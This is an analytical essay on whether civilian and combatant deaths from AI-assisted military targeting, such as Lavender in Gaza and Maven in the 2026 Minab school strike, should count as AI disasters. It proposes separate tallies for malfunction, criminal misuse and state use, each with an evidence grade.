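Someone can accept that Lavender or Maven helped cause a death and still object to listing it among AI disasters. Armies use such software to kill people, so a death may only mean that the software worked as intended. Other objections concern what forecasts are for, whether the dead would have lived without AI, and how anyone could count the deaths.

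### Weapons that work as planned

The Manifold market on AI incidents in 2025 has the plainest version of the first objection, which is that a system has not caused an incident when it kills its intended target. This makes sense in that market because most of its other options are failures, such as self-driving car crashes and medical equipment faults, and a missile that hits an enemy tank doesn't belong with them.

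However, when an army hits civilians by mistake, the killing has not gone as intended. According to Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026), the US military's inquiry attributed the Minab strike to a "targeting error". The missiles worked, but the process that chose their target, which included Maven, failed.

Many deaths in Gaza were foreseen but were not the aim of the strike. Israeli officers said they could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. A program had estimated the civilian deaths beforehand, so they were not accidents.

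Suppose an army strikes 100 houses, each because of one man on a list. Ten of the men are on the list by mistake, and every strike kills the man and five civilians. Of the 600 dead:

- 90 are intended (the real militants);
- 450 are tolerated (the civilians who died with them);
- 60 are mistaken (the ten wrongly listed men and the 50 people with them).

The last 50 count as mistaken because the army accepted their deaths in order to kill a militant who wasn't there. These numbers are invented, apart from the 10% error rate the Israeli officers reported. In this example, a rule that excludes intended targets removes only 90 deaths, or 15%.

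Deaths caused by a product can also be worth counting when the product works as intended. Health statistics include deaths from cigarettes, for example. But "disaster" implies that something went badly wrong, so the word is harder to defend for the 90 militants. The argument that the killing went as intended is therefore a good reason to leave soldiers killed in combat off a list of accidents, but it doesn't apply to most of the civilians.

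### What the forecasts are for

Many people who forecast AI disasters mainly want to know whether humans will lose control of AI. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a warning shot as "a non-existential public display of misalignment". Misalignment means an AI pursues aims its makers didn't want. Nobody has suggested that Maven did this at Minab, so the school strike falls outside this definition.

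It is coherent to exclude killing that goes as intended, but the same rule would exclude deaths from a bomb that a terrorist built with a chatbot's help, because the chatbot did what he wanted. Many forecasts, including the MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey, cover misuse.

War deaths can also show how well people control AI. Some staff at CENTCOM reportedly trusted Maven too much. How well human review worked there matters to anyone who expects it to keep more powerful systems in check.

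Question writers have a more practical objection. If the deaths in Gaza counted, a question about whether AI will kill 1,000 people by 2035 might be settled on the day it opened, and the forecasts would be useless.

A commenter on the 2025 market raised a small case of this, pointing out that a man had used ChatGPT to plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The market's creator agreed that this could be an AI safety incident but thought it "pointless" to add an option that would resolve immediately, so he instead added one for "another" deadly crime planned with a language model.

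The same solution would work for war. Question writers could ask whether an AI-assisted strike before 2030 will kill more civilians than the one at Minab did. When a question excludes war, they could note that in the title. Otherwise, someone who sees a 60% chance that AI will kill 1,000 people may conclude that AI can't yet have contributed to that many deaths.

### Deaths the war would have caused anyway

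Israel would have bombed Gaza without Lavender, and the US would have bombed Iran without Maven. But attributing the deaths to the wars and not to AI, as some people do for this reason, requires an estimate of how many people would have died in the same wars without the software.

If AI accounts for the doubling in scale since 2003 that Admiral Cooper described, the US would have hit about 500 targets on the first day of the Iran war without it, instead of 1,000. AI would then have had to roughly halve civilian deaths per target to leave that day's total unchanged. If CSIS is right that the increase was tenfold, AI would have had to cut deaths per target by about 90%. Nobody has published evidence of either reduction.

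However, a faster daily pace does not necessarily mean a higher total for the war. Planners working at half the speed might have hit the same 13,000 targets in 76 days instead of 38. Unless a ceasefire had come first, AI would then have changed when many people died more than how many died. So the argument that the war would have killed them anyway could be partly right for Iran, but the people who make it have not shown to what extent.

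Changes in policy make the estimate harder. In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. If the officials are right, some of the deaths in Iran resulted from the decision to end it and would have happened with or without Maven.

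The same argument would also exclude deaths that most people want to count, such as those caused by a bomber who used a chatbot but might have managed without it. The creator of the 2025 market accepted official confirmation that AI was directly involved in an incident. He didn't require proof that the incident couldn't have happened without AI, because that would take "unreasonable amounts of speculation". A military count could likewise start with all AI-assisted deaths, and researchers could then estimate how many of them would not have happened without AI.

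### Counting what armies keep secret

When reporters asked Defense Secretary Hegseth's office whether AI had a role at Minab, it referred them to CENTCOM, which declined to comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If armies won't disclose when they use AI, any count of deaths from AI-assisted targeting may look like guesswork. A count of the junior militants and their family members killed this way in Gaza would be close to guesswork.

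But some military uses of AI do become public. The CENTCOM official's statement about Maven's part in the February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria was, according to Airwars, the US military's first such public declaration about individual strikes. Wreckage can also contain evidence of AI, as in Zaporizhzhia, and officers sometimes talk to journalists.

Counts of war deaths are also normally uncertain, and Airwars handles this by giving ranges and grading its sources. An exact official figure may be no more complete. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the total left out everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Counting only deaths where an army admits using AI would also make armies look better the less they admit.

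### A terrorist's attack and a state's

Several definitions of AI harm include a terrorist's AI-aided attack but leave out a state's. In the 2025 market, a deadly crime planned with a language model counts, but a military system that kills its intended target doesn't. If a frontier model gave a terrorist expert help with a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, the deaths would meet the definition of a catastrophic risk in New York's law, but that definition exempts harm from the federal government's lawful activity.

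The usual reasons for exclusion don't explain the difference, because they also apply to the terrorist. His software worked as he wanted, and he might have found another way to kill. If human approval means that the human rather than the AI caused the deaths, that applies at least as well to the terrorist, who approved his own attack. Manifold's rogue-AI question is more consistent, because it excludes all deaths from human decisions in which AI was only a tool.

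The best defence of treating states differently is that they could already do this kind of killing without AI. The US could destroy a school long before it had Maven. But someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a nerve agent has gained a new power, so a list of new dangers should include him. AI companies can also act against him by training their models to refuse such requests and by closing his account.

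States also answer to a separate body of law, the laws of war. Human Rights Watch notes that a government must investigate suspected war crimes by its own forces, prosecute where appropriate and make full reparation for violations, which terrorists rarely do. Killing an enemy soldier in battle is normally lawful, and listing it with a massacre of commuters would blur an important moral difference.

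This is a good argument for separate rules, but it doesn't justify leaving killings by states uncounted. The legal part of the argument depends on governments investigating and publishing what they find, and the Pentagon has withheld its findings on Minab. AI has also given states new abilities, such as Israel's use of Lavender to list low-ranking men quickly.

Civil wars make it harder to decide which killings to exempt. In Libya in 2020, the government in Tripoli was at war with Khalifa Haftar's forces. If each side had killed 60 people with the same drone, a rule that exempts only states would have counted the attack by Haftar's forces but not the government's.

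### What changed after Minab

In a letter dated March 9, 2026, nine days after the strike on the school, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a programme of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding. He wanted to make AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone of our strategy". The decision was due to take effect by the end of September, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Standard. The strike didn't stop the Pentagon from expanding Maven, but officials had probably been preparing the decision since before the war, so it isn't evidence of what they thought about Minab.

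Human Rights Watch called for a congressional hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from fighters, including AI's role in choosing targets. It also wanted the Pentagon to publish its findings and to discipline or prosecute those responsible.

In July Brian Hudson proposed a "civilian stop rule" in his Foreign Policy In Focus commentary. Under the rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review, and a public account of what the system did. Hudson took the idea from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed level. An enemy could exploit the rule by falsely reporting civilian deaths to get an army's software suspended, so much would depend on who decides which evidence is credible.

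Congress has considered milder rules in its defence bill for 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that materially influence the development of targets, which would cover Maven. Hudson calls this a start but notes that it would not pause a system after a disaster or guarantee the public an answer. In the Senate, Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Such a rule would probably not have saved the children in Minab, because a human approved that strike.

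By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense authorization bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). That month, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add robust limits on military AI to the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

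The military has changed more than the law has. Besides making dozens of changes to Maven, it now uses more public information about civilian activity around a target and has stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike, The Yeshiva World reports. These checks might well have identified the school, which had a public website. But the Pentagon is also using AI to replace staff it cut who worked on reducing civilian harm, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Both the cuts and overreliance on AI had reportedly contributed to the strike.

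### Did Minab work as a warning shot?

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, lists what a warning shot needs to work. It must be likely to happen, come early enough, be sudden and unexpected, and make a strong impression. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a policy response must be ready.

The Minab strike was sudden, and the deaths of 123 children made a strong impression, but few people blamed AI at the time. Early reports attributed the strike to an old database entry, and Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site came almost seven months later. Most of the public anger was at the Pentagon, not at AI development.

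The essay argues that the public has grown used to military AI because it arrived gradually, and that backlash is unlikely because the US military sees great benefits "without a clear downside". It discusses Maven but not the Minab school strike, even though it refers to events in July 2026, at least four months after the strike. This is only one essay, but it suggests that even people looking for warning shots in military AI didn't think of Minab as one.

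The drones and ground robots in Ukraine have had even less effect. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. According to the essay, the press treats such attacks as defence-industry news. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%, so people who hear about the robots may want their own army to buy more of them.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, writes about Minab in *Holly's basilisk*, where she accuses Anthropic of involvement in one of the worst war crimes against civilians since Vietnam. Her accusation goes beyond the published evidence about Claude. She also expects people to see the strike as part of a pattern of recklessness "after the warning shot", so she thinks the warning shot is still to come.

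The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicted this kind of response in 2025. Its page *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a disaster caused by a weaker AI probably won't lead to limits on superintelligence, because AI companies can say that smarter AI is the solution. The Pentagon responded to Minab in much this way when it gave Maven more checking to do. As an example of a shock that did have a large effect, the page cites the September 11 attacks, after which the US overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. People seem to have taken the strike on the school as a warning about outdated target records, but hardly at all as one about powerful AI.

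### Separate tallies

Most of the objections to counting these deaths are really objections to adding them to something else. Three separate tallies would avoid that.

1. **Malfunction.** An AI system kills someone by doing something its operators neither directed nor had reason to expect. The pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber killed in Arizona in 2018 would go here.
2. **Criminal misuse.** Someone uses AI to commit a killing outside a war. A nerve-agent attack planned with a chatbot would go here.
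3. **State use.** A party to an armed conflict uses AI to find, choose or hit a target. The tally would include rebel forces despite its name, and would mark each death as intended, tolerated or mistaken.

Each death would go into only one tally. Deaths from suspected war crimes would stay under state use, because moving them to criminal misuse would mean waiting years for a court to rule. Deaths from Lavender's wrong matches would stay there too, because the army had reason to expect those errors.

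Each entry would also have a grade for the evidence that AI played a part. "Documented" means that physical evidence or a published official record shows it. "Reported" means that more than one person with knowledge of the strike has described it, but no record is public. "Weak" means that there is only a single source, or that the evidence shows only that the army was using AI in the wider campaign. All the deaths in this table belong under state use.

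| Deaths | Number | Intended, tolerated or mistaken | Evidence of AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza: people Lavender marked, and those killed with them | Unknown, probably thousands | All three | Reported for the campaign, weak for any one strike |
| Gaza: strike on Ibrahim Biari, 2023 | 126 to 143 civilians | Tolerated or underestimated | Reported |
| Ukraine: soldiers killed by drones with terminal guidance | Unknown | Mostly intended | Weak for most deaths |
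| Ukraine: drone test near Bakhmut, 2024 | 2 soldiers | Intended | Weak |
| Ukraine: Zaporizhzhia gas station, 2026 | 3 civilians | Undecided | Documented |
| Minab school, 2026 | At least 157 | Mistaken | Reported |

The deaths from the Zaporizhzhia drone fit better under state use than under malfunction. The drone may have missed the propane tanks it was searching for, which could be an argument for malfunction, but a drone that flies itself through a city can be expected to hit a wall sometimes.

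The state-use tally would include at least three deaths if it counted only documented cases. Adding the reported cases with a known toll brings it to 286 (3 + 126 + 157). The true number is probably in the thousands, but nobody can yet give a figure for it. Whoever keeps the tally should publish both counts and this rough estimate, because any one of them alone would be misleading. The tally would also need a note that it doesn't subtract lives that AI saved, such as those of people in Ukrainian cities whom AI-guided interceptors protected from Shahed drones.

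Grades would change as evidence appeared. In early March the case for including Minab was weak, because reporters knew only that the US was using Maven in the campaign. Klare then wrote that the school had been on an AI-generated target list, though he considered AI's role in the strike unclear. Bloomberg's sources made the link more directly in September. If the Pentagon publishes its findings, they could make Minab a documented case or remove its 157 deaths from the tally.
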